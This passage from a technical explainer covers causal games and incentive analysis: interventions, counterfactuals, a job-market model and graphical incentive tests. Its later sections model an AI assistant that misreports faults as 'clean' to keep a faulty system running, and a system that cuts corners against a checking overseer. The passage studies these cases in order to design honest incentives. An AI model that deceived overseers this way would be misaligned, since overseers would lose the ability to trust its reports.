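The some-go equilibrium also shows the difference between observing and forcing. All the graduates we observe there are hard-working and get 4. If we force everyone to go, the graduates include lazy workers, and their average falls to 7/2.

Some questions have a definite answer despite the wide interval. For example, secretly forcing the worker to go never raises her expected payoff above its equilibrium level. The payoff falls from 5 to at most 7/2 in the nobody-goes equilibria, falls from 4 to 7/2 in the some-go equilibrium, and stays at 7/2 in the others.

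### Sending them openly

If the firm knows that every worker must go, it can adapt. This is a pre-policy intervention, which we represent by changing a mechanism variable. We replace the worker's rationality relation with the fixed rule "always go" and let the hiring system play a best response. Half of the graduates are now hard-working, so the system hires all of them and the worker gets exactly 7/2, whereas lower values were also possible when the firm did not know.

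Hammond and colleagues work through a different public policy, a lottery that sends half of the workers to university regardless of temperament. A degree no longer says anything about the worker. The system therefore faces an even chance of a hard worker whether or not the applicant has a degree, and it hires everyone. The worker gets 5 and pays the average university cost half of the time:

$$5-\tfrac12\times\tfrac32=\tfrac{17}{4}$$

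We can compare this with the same lottery run in secret. In the some-go equilibrium, workers who win a place get 7/2 on average. Those who lose the lottery have a 4/5 chance of a job and get 4 on average, so the overall average is 15/4. In the nobody-goes equilibria, the average is 7/4 + 5q/2, which ranges from 7/4 to 17/4. In the everybody-goes equilibria, it is between 7/4 and 13/4, depending on how the system treats non-graduates. So the worker never does better under the secret lottery than under the public one, and she can do worse by as much as 5/2.

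Observing the lottery rule differs from imposing it. No equilibrium contains the rule, because some worker would always gain by dropping it, so conditioning on it leaves an empty set of answers. The set would not be empty if the worker accepted any payoff within 3/4 of the best available. Following the lottery rule while the system hires everyone would then be a rational outcome, because it gives the worker 17/4, which is exactly 3/4 less than the best available payoff of 5.

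Despite their names, pre-policy and post-policy interventions differ in what the agents know, not in timing. A government could introduce its lottery years before the firm builds a hiring system, and the lottery would still be a post-policy intervention if the firm never heard about it.

Hammond and colleagues also apply a pre-policy intervention to the British home insurance market. Insurers charged new customers less than renewing ones, and the regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, proposed to ban this practice. In the model, each of two firms sets its price knowing which of them currently insures the customer. The ban removes that information link, and the firms choose new pricing rules. The paper finds that the firms then charge £288 and £250, and that customers are about £29 worse off on average, although the regulator expected them to gain.

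But those prices don't appear to be an equilibrium. The dearer firm, which charges £288, starts with 60% of the customers. Switching costs £38 for 72% of all customers, which equals the price gap, so those who start with the dearer firm are indifferent between staying and leaving. If they stay, the cheaper firm could win them by cutting its price by £1, which would roughly double its profit. If they leave, the dearer firm could keep them by cutting its own price by £1, which would more than triple its profit. The graph represents the ban correctly, but the £29 figure depends on those prices.

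### When only some agents know

The interventions discussed so far were known either to every agent before it chose its policy or to none. Many real changes are known to only some of the agents. Fox gives the example of a supply chain in which one company's production is disrupted. The effect on the whole chain depends on which of the other companies know about the disruption and how each of them adapts.

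Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, allow for interventions that are visible to some agents and hidden from others. They define four primitive interventions and show that any intervention is a combination of these. Their applications include rewards that only some agents can see, and commitments that an agent makes openly or in secret.

The overseer example from the background section shows how partial visibility can change a result. Suppose a check now lowers the overseer's payoff by 2 instead of 1. If both sides know, the AI system cuts corners half of the time and the overseer's expected payoff is −2. If only the overseer knows, the system still cuts corners one time in four. Leaving the work unchecked then lowers the overseer's payoff by 1/4 × 4 = 1 on average, which is less than a check would, so the overseer stops checking and gets −1.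 If neither side knows, the overseer keeps checking one time in three and gets −4/3. The overseer therefore does best when it knows of the change and hides it from the system.

In the job market example, by contrast, the firm gains from making a commitment. Without one, it gets 1/2 in every equilibrium. Suppose it publicly binds its system to hire all graduates and 61% of non-graduates. Hard workers then prefer to go to university, since going gives them 4 and not going gives them 5 × 0.61 = 3.05. Lazy workers prefer not to go, since going gives them 3 and not going gives them 3.05. The firm gets 1/2 × 3 − 1/2 × 0.61 × 2 = 0.89. The commitment has to be binding because, once all the non-graduates are lazy, the firm would rather reject them all.

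If the firm adopts the same rule in secret, the workers don't respond. Starting from an equilibrium in which nobody goes, the firm would turn away 39% of a pool that was worth hiring, and its payoff would drop from 0.50 to 0.11. The rule helps the firm only by changing what workers do, so the workers have to know about it.

### What if she had gone?

A worker did not go to university. What would her payoff have been if she had? This is a counterfactual question, because what she actually did is evidence about her temperament, which stays the same in the imagined case. In a structural causal game, the three standard steps become:

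1. Abduction: for each equilibrium that fits the evidence, update the probabilities of the background variables.
2. Action: make the change. If the agents know about it, work out their new decision rules.
3. Prediction: run the model forward and collect the answers.

Here the firm doesn't know about the change, so each equilibrium carries over to the imagined case. The equilibria in which everybody goes don't fit the evidence, which leaves two families of equilibria.

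In the some-go equilibrium, all the lazy workers and half of the hard-working ones don't go to university, so a worker who didn't go is lazy with probability 2/3. If she had gone, the system would have hired her, and going would have lowered her payoff by 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 2 = 5/3 on average. Her expected payoff would have been 5 − 5/3 = 10/3.

In the nobody-goes equilibria, staying away says nothing about temperament, so the cost is 3/2 and the payoff is 5q − 3/2.

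The preprint prints {7/2} as the whole answer. That value is correct only for the nobody-goes equilibrium with q = 1. The some-go figure must be 10/3 if the paper's other results are right. In that equilibrium, the quarter of workers who go get 4. If the other three quarters would get 10/3 by going, forcing everyone to go gives

$$\tfrac14\times4+\tfrac34\times\tfrac{10}{3}=\tfrac72$$

which matches the result for secret forced attendance. With 7/2 in place of 10/3, the total would be 29/8, and the two results would contradict each other.

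The worker's expected payoffs are easier to compare side by side:

| Equilibrium | No intervention | Workers who went | Everyone, if secretly forced to go | Workers who stayed away, had they gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nobody goes** | 5 | none went | 5q − 3/2 | 5q − 3/2 |
| **Some go** | 4 | 4 | 7/2 | 10/3 |
| **Everybody goes** | 7/2 | 7/2 | 7/2 | none stayed away |

As sets, the last two columns both cover every number from −3/2 to 7/2, because 10/3 lies inside that interval. We can see the difference between the intervention and the counterfactual only within the some-go equilibrium, and it grows if we know more about the worker. Fox asks what would have happened to a worker known to be lazy. In the some-go equilibrium, the system would have hired her and she would have got 3.

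### Random choices in an imagined world

To answer a counterfactual question, we also need to know how an agent uses chance to reach a decision, which its decision rule doesn't specify. Suppose a system hires 80% of graduates and 50% of non-graduates (these rates are invented), and it has rejected a particular non-graduate. Those rates don't determine whether it would have hired her if she had a degree.

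The system could run any of three programs that have the same decision rule but give different chances that she would have been hired as a graduate. The first draws one random number between 0 and 1 for each applicant, and hires a graduate if the number is at most 0.8 and a non-graduate if it is at most 0.5. Since she was rejected, her number was above 0.5, and the probability that it was low enough for a graduate is 0.3/0.5 = 60%. The second program differs only in that it hires graduates whose number is above 0.2, so it would certainly have hired her as a graduate. The third makes separate draws for graduates and non-graduates, so her rejection gives no information about the graduate draw, and the chance is 80%.

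Hammond and colleagues give each decision a background variable that contains an independent draw for every situation the agent might face and for every rule it might use. This fits the idea of a behavioural policy. They propose it for cases where the modeller has no other knowledge of how the agent randomises. Someone with access to the hiring program's code could use the actual function instead and might get a different answer.

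### Which equilibrium would have held?

If agents know about the imagined change, they may choose different decision rules, and we have to decide how much we can infer about the imagined equilibrium from the actual one. Hammond and colleagues consider two principles. Under the simplicity principle, we recompute every decision rule, so the equilibrium the agents actually played has no bearing on the imagined one. Under the closest-possible-world principle, we keep every rule that the change cannot affect and recompute the rest.

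One of the paper's questions has the same answer under both principles. A worker's rule is never to go to university. What would she get if her rule were always to go, and the firm knew? The intervention fixes her rule, and the hiring rule depends on hers, so both principles require us to recompute the hiring rule. The system then hires all graduates, and she gets 7/2.

The principles give different answers when a change is irrelevant to the agents. Suppose again that the worker never goes to university, so she gets 5, and imagine that the university had publicly switched to a different paper for its degree certificates. No decision depends on the paper. If we recompute every rule, all three families of equilibria become possible again and the answer is {7/2, 4, 5}, whereas keeping the rules that the paper can't affect gives 5.

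Keeping the unaffected rules seems clearly right in this case, but it takes more work, because one has to trace the effects of a change through cycles in which agents may have several best responses. Hammond and colleagues give an algorithm for this but use the simplicity principle in the rest of their paper, partly because it is closer to earlier work on causal models with cycles.

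## In what sense causal games only extend older theory

A theory extends an older one conservatively if every question that can be posed in the older theory keeps its old answer. Negative numbers extend the arithmetic of counting numbers in this way, since 5 − 7 gains an answer and 7 − 5 is still 2. Causal games build on both Pearl's causal models and game theory, so we have to check whether they extend both conservatively. If they do, they add no new principle of rational choice, and anyone who doubts that real agents play equilibria should have the same doubt about causal games. The results of Hammond and colleagues support the claim that the extension is conservative, with one exception that concerns subgame perfection.

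### Taking the agents away

Causal games belong to a family of nine models, which differ in the number of agents and in the questions they can answer:

| | No agents | One agent | Several agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Predictions** | Bayesian network | influence diagram | MAID |
| **Interventions** | causal Bayesian network | causal influence diagram | causal game |
| **Counterfactuals** | structural causal model | structural causal influence model | structural causal game |

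A causal game is a MAID that meets an extra condition, and a structural causal game is a causal game that meets a further one. Each step down the table therefore covers fewer models but lets us answer more questions about them. We compute the equilibria of a causal game the same way we would if its arrows represented only probabilistic dependence. Adding mechanism variables doesn't change the answers we could already get from the MAID either, because once we fix the probability tables and decision rules, every outcome has the same probability as before.

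We can move left in the table by fixing decision rules. In the job market's some-go equilibrium, the system hires every graduate and 4/5 of non-graduates. If we replace the hiring decision with a chance node that has these probabilities, the worker is the only agent left and the game becomes a causal influence diagram. A lazy worker should then not go to university, while a hard worker is indifferent and may go with any probability. In the full game that probability had to be one half, or the firm would have had a reason to change its hiring rule. This requirement disappears in the smaller model, which leaves out the firm's payoffs and takes its hiring rule as given.

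If we also fix the worker's rule, we get an ordinary causal Bayesian network. A quarter of workers go to university and all of them get a job, as do 4/5 of the rest, so 85% are hired. We can calculate the effect of forcing everyone to go with Pearl's usual method of deleting arrows, and the share hired rises to 100%. This part of the claim is true by definition, because a causal game must become a causal Bayesian network whatever policies we fix.

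### Translating to and from game trees

Whether MAIDs preserve the theory of game trees, also called extensive-form games, is a matter for proof, and Hammond and colleagues supply one by way of two translation procedures. To turn a MAID into a tree:

1. List the chance and decision variables in an order that respects the arrows.
2. Split the tree on each variable in turn, and take the probability of each chance branch from that variable's table.
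3. Put two nodes for the same decision into one information set if the paths to them agree on everything the agent observes.
4. At the end of each path, write down each agent's expected total utility.

Several orders of the variables may be consistent with the arrows, so one MAID can give several trees. For the warehouse robots, Speed has to come first, but Breakage and Patrol can follow in either order. If we only want the equilibria, we can split on just the decisions and the variables that agents observe. This removes Breakage and leaves a tree with four endings instead of up to eight.

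The reverse translation, from tree to MAID, needs information that a tree doesn't contain. In the job-market tree, the hiring decision appears at four nodes in two information sets, one for graduates and one for non-graduates. The tree doesn't mark these nodes as the same real-world variable, so the modeller has to group them into what Hammond and colleagues call an intervention set. Without this grouping, each information set becomes a separate variable, and the resulting MAID is still equivalent to the tree but may be larger than necessary. No path may pass through an intervention set twice, which excludes absent-minded players, who can face the same decision twice without noticing.

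A tree and a MAID count as equivalent if their policies match up and matching policies give every agent the same expected utility. The matching ignores what a policy prescribes in situations that could never arise. Both procedures produce equivalent models, with these consequences:

- A set of policies is a Nash equilibrium in the tree exactly when it is one in the MAID.
- The same holds for trembling-hand perfect equilibria.
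- Every subgame-perfect equilibrium of the MAID is subgame-perfect in the tree, but the converse can fail.

The converse fails in the earlier example where the firm cared only about the degree. "Never go to university" and "hire nobody" were subgame-perfect policies in the tree but not in the MAID, so the two representations give different answers to a question that could already be posed in the older theory. We can keep the name "subgame perfection" for MAIDs if we treat it as a stricter concept than the original. But anyone who reports that a game has only one subgame-perfect equilibrium then needs to say which representation they used.

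The stricter concept also depends on which arrows the modeller left out, and turning a MAID into a tree and back can add them. The procedure for turning trees into MAIDs gives every chance and utility node an arrow from everything that precedes it in the tree. The MAID for this vacancy would therefore gain an arrow from Temperament to the firm's payoff, even though the payoff doesn't vary with temperament. That arrow reopens the path through the collider, so the smaller subgames disappear and "hire nobody" becomes subgame-perfect again. To recover the original graph, we would have to compare the payoffs and delete every arrow that makes no difference.

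### Questions that the older theories could not ask

Some of what causal games offer was already available in older theory. Game theorists have always been able to change a game and solve it again, which is often all that a pre-policy intervention requires. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge this about their insurance example. Once the policies are fixed, a post-policy intervention is an ordinary do(). With causal games, analysts can study both kinds of intervention, or a mixture of them, in one model. The mechanism variables also show which decision rules a change can affect, so in a large game we may not have to work out every rule again.

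Game trees can answer some causal questions too. An intervention on a tree replaces the probabilities at a group of nodes, but the new probabilities can depend only on what comes earlier in the tree. Suppose we want to make robot two patrol exactly when something is broken. We can describe this intervention in the tree that puts Breakage before Patrol, but not in the tree that puts Patrol first.

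The order of variables in a game tree can change the answer to a counterfactual question. Suppose robot one moved quickly, something broke, and robot two stayed put. Would it still have broken if robot two had patrolled, given that a patrol repairs damage but doesn't prevent it? The standard procedure for trees keeps what happened before the imagined change and resamples everything after it. So it would certainly have broken if Breakage comes before Patrol in the tree, but the probability goes back to 1/3 if Patrol comes first. Both trees give the same probabilities for everything that can actually happen. Putting all the chance moves at the top of the tree solves the problem, and a structural causal game does much the same with its background variables.

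The one remaining novelty is that a causal question can range over equilibria, as the job-market questions did. Hammond and colleagues regard "settable systems", developed by Halbert White and Karim Chalak, as perhaps the closest earlier framework. These also combine causation with optimisation and equilibrium, but the modeller has to specify the procedure that selects one equilibrium from many. A settable system will give a more precise answer if that procedure is known, but a causal game can give a set of answers without it.

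### The causal assumption that strategy rules out

Causal games drop only one standard causal assumption, the independence of mechanisms. They have to drop it because whether a decision rule is rational depends on other decision rules and probability tables in the game.

In the nobody-goes case, the system would no longer hire everyone if the share of hard workers fell to one in five. A modeller who treated the hiring rule as an independent mechanism would predict that the system keeps hiring everyone. This is correct only while the firm doesn't know about the fall. Economists know this problem from Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that past behaviour is a poor guide to the effects of a new policy because people change their decision rules in response.

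The assumption that mechanisms are independent fails only for decision rules. The mechanised graph has no arrows into the mechanisms of chance and utility nodes, so those mechanisms stay independent of one another. A model without decisions has no decision rules, so Pearl's theory applies to it unchanged. However, dropping the assumption overturns some answers that people reached by treating an agent's behaviour as a fixed mechanism.

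### The assumptions that causal games keep

Causal games take over most of the usual assumptions of game theory:

- All agents know the probabilities and payoffs. Hammond and colleagues describe this as a common prior, and leave the complications of relaxing it to others.
- All agents know the graph.
- Payoffs are numbers, and agents compare policies by their expected total payoff.
- There are finitely many variables and, by default, each has finitely many values.
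- The object-level graph has no loops, so the modeller has to represent feedback as a series of time steps.

Structural causal games add the assumption, taken from causal modelling, that the background variables are independent of one another. If two variables have a common cause, the modeller has to draw that cause as a node. The modeller also fixes the set of agents from the start, and the later objection about embedded agents applies to this assumption.

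Players with a common prior can still have private information. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova, 2025) distinguishes imperfect information (uncertainty about what has happened in the game so far) from incomplete information (uncertainty about the structure of the game itself). A Bayesian game handles incomplete information by giving each player a type, drawn from a distribution that everyone knows. A MAID can represent a type as a chance node. In the job market example, the worker's type is their temperament, which only they observe.

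This device doesn't work when agents disagree about the distribution itself. Suppose the firm believes half of all workers are hard-working, but the workers think the firm believes only one in five are. Temperament has a single probability table, which every agent knows, so the MAID cannot represent the workers' mistaken belief about the firm. In 2025 Jack Foxabbott, Rohan Subramani and Francis Rhys Ward introduced incomplete-information MAIDs, in which agents can hold different beliefs about which game they are playing and about what the others believe. The extension matters for AI safety because a system under evaluation and its evaluators may disagree about whether a test is taking place.

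Agents may also be unsure what causes what. Mauricio Gonzalez-Soto and colleagues had already defined a kind of causal game in 2019 in which an unknown causal model determines the outcomes. Hammond and colleagues consider it essentially a Bayesian game, and more restricted than their own causal games. An ordinary causal game could represent this uncertainty with a chance node that selects the true causal structure, as long as all the candidate structures fit into one graph without loops. They don't fit if A causes B in one candidate and B causes A in another.

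Forgetful agents are different, because the definition of a MAID already permits them. Fox and co-authors used mixed policies for such agents in 2023, but a mixed policy can correlate two decisions that the graph shows as independent, and d-separation tests can then give wrong results. We can repair the graph by giving the two decisions a common parent, which represents the agent's initial random draw. But Hammond and colleagues show that this new parent can open a path between two other agents, so that one agent's rule becomes relevant to another's.

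Benthall and Lujan (2026), in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, relax other restrictions, so far only for a single agent. In their models, earlier events can limit which actions are available, and some input variables can have no probability distribution until the modeller connects them to another model. They illustrate this with a consumer who lives for two periods. She starts with savings b₁ and income y₁, spends c₁, and carries over

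$$a_1=b_1+y_1-c_1$$

Her savings earn a gross return R, so she enters the second period with b₂ = Ra₁ and receives a further income y₂. She can't spend more than she has in either period. The variable a₁ is the only link between the periods, so we can split the model there and solve the second half first. Since nothing comes afterwards, she should spend everything she has left, b₂ + y₂. We then choose c₁ to maximise

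$$u(c_1)+\beta\,u\big(R(b_1+y_1-c_1)+y_2\big)$$

where u is her utility from spending and β is the weight she gives to the future. A joint choice of two amounts has become a choice of one.

Repeating such a model over time gives a structural causal decision process. The partially observable Markov decision process, the standard model of repeated decisions under partial observation, assumes the agent forms its beliefs rationally. Benthall and Lujan drop that assumption, so their processes can represent what an agent chooses to remember and the resources this takes. They leave the extension to several agents for future work.

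### Size, speed and fit

Hammond and colleagues list compactness and visible dependencies as advantages of causal games, but they also describe cases in which game trees do better. Trees are better suited to lopsided games, in which one move ends play at once and another leads to several more rounds. A causal game gives every variable a value on every path, so it needs dummy values for the rounds that never take place. Trees are also more natural when A depends on B in some circumstances and B depends on A in others. Game theorists have also studied trees far more, so someone who needs an unusual equilibrium concept is more likely to find it defined for trees.

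To compare speeds, Hammond and colleagues built a family of games in which an odd number of players all choose heads or tails at the same time. The first player gets 1 if everyone chooses heads and 0 otherwise. The others play matching pennies in pairs, where one member of each pair wins if their coins match and the other wins if they differ.

With nine players, there are 2⁹ = 512 combinations of choices, and the tree has no subgame smaller than the whole game. In the MAID, each of the four pairs forms its own subgame, in which both players should toss fair coins. Once we have solved the pairs, we can see that the first player should choose heads, because heads wins with probability 1/256 and tails never wins. Solving the MAID was about a thousand times faster than solving the tree, averaged over seven runs.

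This is a favourable case, because the game was designed to split into pairs. No efficient method is known for finding equilibria in general, and MAIDs save time only by breaking a game into smaller pieces. Hammond and colleagues expect the MAID and the tree to take about equally long when neither has any smaller subgames.

The software behind the test is PyCID, an open-source Python library. It finds all the equilibria in which no agent randomises, and for two-agent games it uses a separate solver to look for equilibria with randomisation. According to the 2023 paper, PyCID supports predictions and interventions in multi-agent games, but the paper doesn't list general counterfactual queries among the library's functions. Users have to supply the graph, the probabilities and every agent's payoffs. Vonk and colleagues report that researchers often avoid both causal and game-theoretic models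 because they find them hard to understand and implement. As of 2025, the same team had found few practical applications that combined the two.

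## Incentives with one agent and with several

Everitt and colleagues define four incentive concepts for one agent making one decision, and give a test for each that uses only the graph, not the probabilities or payoffs.

In one example, a university predicts applicants' grades to decide whom to admit. It wants accurate predictions but doesn't want the system to treat applicants differently because of race or gender. The graph contains the chain Race → High school → Education → Grade. The system's inputs are each applicant's high school and gender, so both have arrows into the decision, Predicted grade. The utility node, Accuracy, has arrows from Predicted grade and Grade. In this hypothetical cohort, race affects which school a student attends, and gender has no effect on grades.

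In this invented example, two racial groups, A and B, are equally large, and 80% of group A but only 20% of group B attend a strong school. Students from strong schools get a high grade 70% of the time, and those from weak schools 40% of the time. The system earns 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. Its best policy is to predict high grades for students from strong schools and low grades for those from weak schools, which makes it right 65% of the time.

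### Four incentive concepts

A variable has **value of information** if the agent could get more expected utility by observing it before deciding. If V* is the highest expected utility that any policy can reach, X has value of information when

$$V^*(\text{with } X\to D)\;>\;V^*(\text{without } X\to D)$$

If it couldn't see the school, the system would predict a high grade for everyone and be right 55% of the time, so seeing the school raises its accuracy by ten percentage points.

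To test whether a variable X has value of information for a decision D, we add the arrow X → D if it is missing and check whether D and its other parents d-separate X from the utility nodes that D can affect. If they do, X has no value of information. School can have value because a path links it to Accuracy through Education and Grade. Gender has no such path. Race has one, but observing the school blocks it, so race adds nothing once the system knows the school.

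An information link that fails this test is nonrequisite, which means the agent can ignore it without loss. Deleting all such links gives the minimal reduction of the graph. Here, the only such link is Gender → Predicted grade.

A variable has a **response incentive** if every optimal policy responds to it. A policy responds to X if, for some setting ε of the background variables, an intervention on X would change the decision:

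$$D_x(\varepsilon)\neq D(\varepsilon)$$

A response incentive on X is possible exactly when the minimal reduction has a directed path from X to the decision D. Race has such a path, through High school. If their race had been different, some applicants would have gone to a different school and received a different prediction.

Counterfactual fairness requires that changing an applicant's race, along with whatever follows from it, would not change the prediction. Everitt and colleagues prove that every optimal policy violates this requirement exactly when race has a response incentive. The system could also discriminate by gender, which it observes, but doing so would not improve its performance.

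The paper's remedy is to hide the school from the system. This removes the response incentive on race, but with the numbers above it lowers accuracy by ten points. It also gives race value of information, because knowing the applicant's race would raise accuracy from 55% to 59%. A system that found a proxy for race in its other data would therefore have an incentive to use it. In other applications, designers want a response incentive, for example on a shutdown button.

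A variable has **value of control** if the agent would gain from being able to set it. Formally,

$$\max_{\pi}\mathbb E_\pi[\mathcal U]\;<\;\max_{\pi,\,g^X}\mathbb E_\pi[\mathcal U_{g^X}]$$

where 𝒰 is total utility and g^X is any new rule for how X depends on its parents. The graphical condition is a directed path from X to a utility node in the minimal reduction. If the system could send every applicant to a strong school, it could predict a high grade every time and be right 70% of the time. So High school has value of control, even though a prediction can't change where the applicant went to school.

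That is a poor guide to behaviour, as Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, point out about an earlier definition of this kind. A chess program would always have an incentive to make its opponent resign at once, even if it had no way to bring this about. An **instrumental control incentive** therefore also requires that the agent's decision can affect the variable. It exists for X, given observations pa_D, if every optimal policy π* satisfies

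$$\mathbb E_{\pi^*}[\mathcal U_{X_d}\mid \mathrm{pa}_D]\neq\mathbb E_{\pi^*}[\mathcal U\mid \mathrm{pa}_D]$$

for some alternative decision d. On the left, X takes the value it would have had under d, while everything else responds to the actual decision. In the recommender example, the two sides were 1.6 and 2.5 clicks. The graphical condition is a directed path D → … → X → … → U.

Accuracy is the only variable in the grade-prediction example, other than the decision itself, that meets this condition. But if the university published its predictions and students with low predictions became discouraged, the graph would gain an arrow from Predicted grade to Grade. The system could then have an incentive to make its predictions come true.

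The results for the other variables depend partly on whether the system sees the school:

| | Value of information | Response incentive | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gender** | no | no | no | no |
| **Race** | only if school is hidden | only if school is visible | possible | no |
| **High school** | possible | only if school is visible | possible | no |
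| **Education** | possible | no | possible | no |
| **Grade** | possible | no | possible | no |

Instrumental control incentives leave out side effects. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) covers these with an impact incentive, which exists when every optimal policy moves a variable away from its value under some baseline policy. An impact incentive requires directed paths from the decision to the variable and to a utility node, but the variable need not lie on the path to the utility node. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) likewise defines "reward influence incentives" broadly enough to include some influence that would otherwise count as an accidental side effect.

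### Possible for some numbers

Everitt and colleagues prove that all four tests are sound and complete. A test is sound if the incentive is absent whenever the graph fails, whatever the numbers. It is complete if, whenever the graph passes, the incentive is present for at least one choice of numbers, so no test using only the graph could correctly rule out more cases. They say a graph that passes "admits" the incentive.

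Soundness is easy to see for instrumental control. If no path runs from D through X to a utility node, then either D can't change X or X can't change utility, so replacing X with X_d makes no difference to utility.

To prove completeness, we let every variable on the path take the value 0 or 1 and copy the one before it, and we set everything else to 0. The agent should choose 1, which gives a utility of 1. If X were instead 0, as it would be if the agent chose 0, the rest of the path would copy that value and the utility would be 0.

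These numbers are artificial, so an incentive that the graph admits may well be absent in practice. Suppose the system can't see the school, and 40% of group B attend a strong school instead of 20%. Then 64% of group A and 52% of group B get high grades. Race is still informative about grades, but the best prediction is "high" for both groups, so knowing race doesn't improve the prediction. Small changes to the numbers would not alter that.

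By contrast, variables that are not d-separated in a graph are dependent for almost all parameter values. Carey suggests that similar arguments might show how often incentives are present when the graph admits them. An exact analogue fails for value of information, which can be zero over a whole range of parameter values, as in the race example. The tests also don't measure how strong an incentive is.

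Negative results are therefore more useful for safety. *MONA* (2025) uses the instrumental control test to compare ordinary reinforcement learning with a method that rewards each action for its immediate result and for an approval score. Under ordinary training, an action can have a control incentive on every later state and reward, but under the new method it can have one only on the current state, the immediate reward and the approval. The paper's theorem states that the agents have these incentives, but the test establishes only that they are possible. The paper's claim that the new method creates no incentive to control later states holds for any numbers assigned to the diagram.

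### Another agent in the environment

Both *MONA* and the grade example analyse one decision in an environment that doesn't adapt. If other nodes are also decisions, we can again fix their policies and treat them as chance nodes. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, object that policies do adapt. Except for response incentives, the concepts above concern what would happen if the agent gained information or control, and other agents might then change their policies.

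In an invented example, a system is faulty with probability 0.2. An AI assistant sees whether it is faulty and reports "clean" or "fault". A human overseer sees only the report and decides whether to run the system or stop it. The assistant gets 1 if the system runs and 0 if it doesn't. The overseer gets 1 for running a fault-free system, −5 for running a faulty one and 0 for stopping.

The graph has an information link from Fault to Report and another from Report to the overseer's decision, Run. Arrows lead from Run to both payoffs and from Fault to the overseer's payoff.

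Suppose the overseer always trusts the report. We can then replace Run with a chance node that copies the report. The assistant does best by always reporting "clean", which gives it a payoff of 1. Reporting "fault" would stop the system and give the assistant 0, so the assistant has an instrumental control incentive on Run. The overseer's expected payoff is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2.

But an overseer who understood the assistant's policy would not keep trusting it, since always stopping gives 0. To find the equilibria, suppose the overseer is more likely to run the system after one report than after the other. The assistant would then always send the more favourable report, which would carry no information, and the overseer would do better to stop. So in equilibrium the overseer must treat both reports alike. Running without information loses 0.2 on average, so the overseer always stops, and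 both sides get 0. If the assistant could commit to honest reports, each would get 0.8.

In equilibrium, the assistant has no instrumental control incentive on Run, because neither report would change the overseer's decision. The path Report → Run → assistant's payoff still exists in both cases. The test correctly shows that an incentive is possible, but whether one is present depends on the overseer's policy.

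Neither result adequately describes the assistant's incentives. Assuming a trusting overseer leaves out how the overseer adapts to the assistant. The equilibrium alone shows no incentive to influence the overseer, even though the overseer ignores the reports because the assistant would exploit any trust in them. A multi-agent concept should be able to represent both the assistant's incentive to exploit trust and the overseer's response to it.

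The single-agent tests can still rule out incentives in a diagram with several agents if the other agents' policies are held fixed. Fixing the overseer's policy leaves an ordinary one-agent diagram, so an incentive that the tests rule out is absent whatever fixed policy the overseer follows. Here, Fault → Report is nonrequisite because the assistant's payoff depends only on Run. We can therefore tell from the graph that no fixed overseer policy gives the assistant a reason to make its report depend on the fault.

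### Reading the overseer's response from the graph

We can go further by applying the same reasoning to the overseer:

1. The assistant gains nothing by using what it knows about the fault, so we delete Fault → Report.
2. The report now carries no information about the fault, so it is useless to the overseer, and we delete Report → Run.
3. The report no longer affects any payoff, so the assistant has no reason to prefer one report to the other.

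What remains is an overseer who must decide without information, and who therefore stops the system. We needed payoffs only for that last step.

Antos and Pfeffer (2012), in *Identifying reasoning patterns in games*, turn this kind of reasoning into an algorithm for MAIDs. It deletes useless information links and replaces any decision that its owner has no reason to care about with a uniform random draw, then repeats until nothing changes. To decide whether an agent has a reason to care, it looks for four patterns of paths:

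- **Direct effect:** the decision affects the agent's own payoff without passing through another agent's decision.
- **Manipulation:** the decision affects another agent's payoff, which leads that agent to act in a way that helps the first.
- **Signalling:** the agent knows something that another agent would find useful, and conveys it through its action in order to get a favourable response.
- **Revealing or denying:** the agent controls how much another agent can learn, without necessarily knowing the information itself.

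*On the Reasoning Patterns of Agents in Games* (Pfeffer and Gal, 2007) showed that these patterns cover every case in which an agent cares about its decision, provided that agents draw only distinctions that matter to them. It also showed that, for each pattern, some choice of parameters gives the agent a reason to care. Together these results come close to a sound and complete test for several agents, but they concern whether a decision matters to the agent, not which variable the agent would use it to control.

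The proviso about distinctions excludes an overseer who still acts on the assistant's reports once they carry no information, because that overseer is drawing a distinction that doesn't matter. Safety researchers may worry about exactly this kind of overseer, who goes on trusting reports out of habit. The algorithm also guarantees only that an equilibrium of the simplified game is an equilibrium of the original, so simplifying the game may lose some of the original equilibria.

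The analysis suggests that a designer would have to make the assistant's payoff depend on whether the system is faulty. Suppose the assistant loses 2 whenever a faulty system runs, which adds an arrow from Fault to its payoff. Fault → Report is then requisite, so no arrows are deleted. Running a faulty system now gives the assistant 1 − 2 = −1, so it prefers to report faults honestly. Honest reporting by the assistant and trust by the overseer form an equilibrium in which both get 0.8. With a penalty of only 0.5, the graph would be the same, but the assistant would still gain from running a faulty system and the honest equilibrium would disappear.

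In the honest equilibrium, the assistant again has an instrumental control incentive on Run, because its report determines whether the system runs. So an incentive to influence the overseer doesn't imply an incentive to mislead.

### Influence through a known policy

Carey expects the single-agent tests to err in both directions when there are several agents. They can allow an incentive that equilibrium rules out, as they do for the assistant. They can also miss an incentive when another agent observes a policy and responds to it, because the policy's influence may follow a path that the original graph doesn't show.

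The job-market example contains a case of the second kind. The arrow runs from University to the hiring decision, so the single-agent test rules out an instrumental control incentive for the firm on University. Yet the firm's public commitment to a hiring rule helped it only because the commitment changed which workers went to university. Everitt, Fox and colleagues mention another case from machine learning: the "actor" in actor-critic training acts as if it were trying to control the state, although it fails the single-agent test.

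The mechanised graph does contain a route for the firm's influence:

hiring rule → worker's rule → University → firm's payoff

One could therefore look for paths through decision rules as well as through actions. But the firm gained only because its commitment was public and binding, so a test on the mechanised graph would need to account for which policies an agent can announce and commit to.

The effect of information also depends on who knows about it. Everitt, Fox and colleagues note that an agent with more information can be worse off, because others may become more cautious. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a used car is sound with probability 0.6. A sound car is worth 1.2 to its seller and 2 to a buyer, a faulty one is worth nothing to either, and the price is 1. If neither side knows the car's condition, the seller expects only 0.72 from keeping it, so she offers it for sale.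 The buyer expects a gain of 0.6 × 2 − 1 = 0.2 and accepts.

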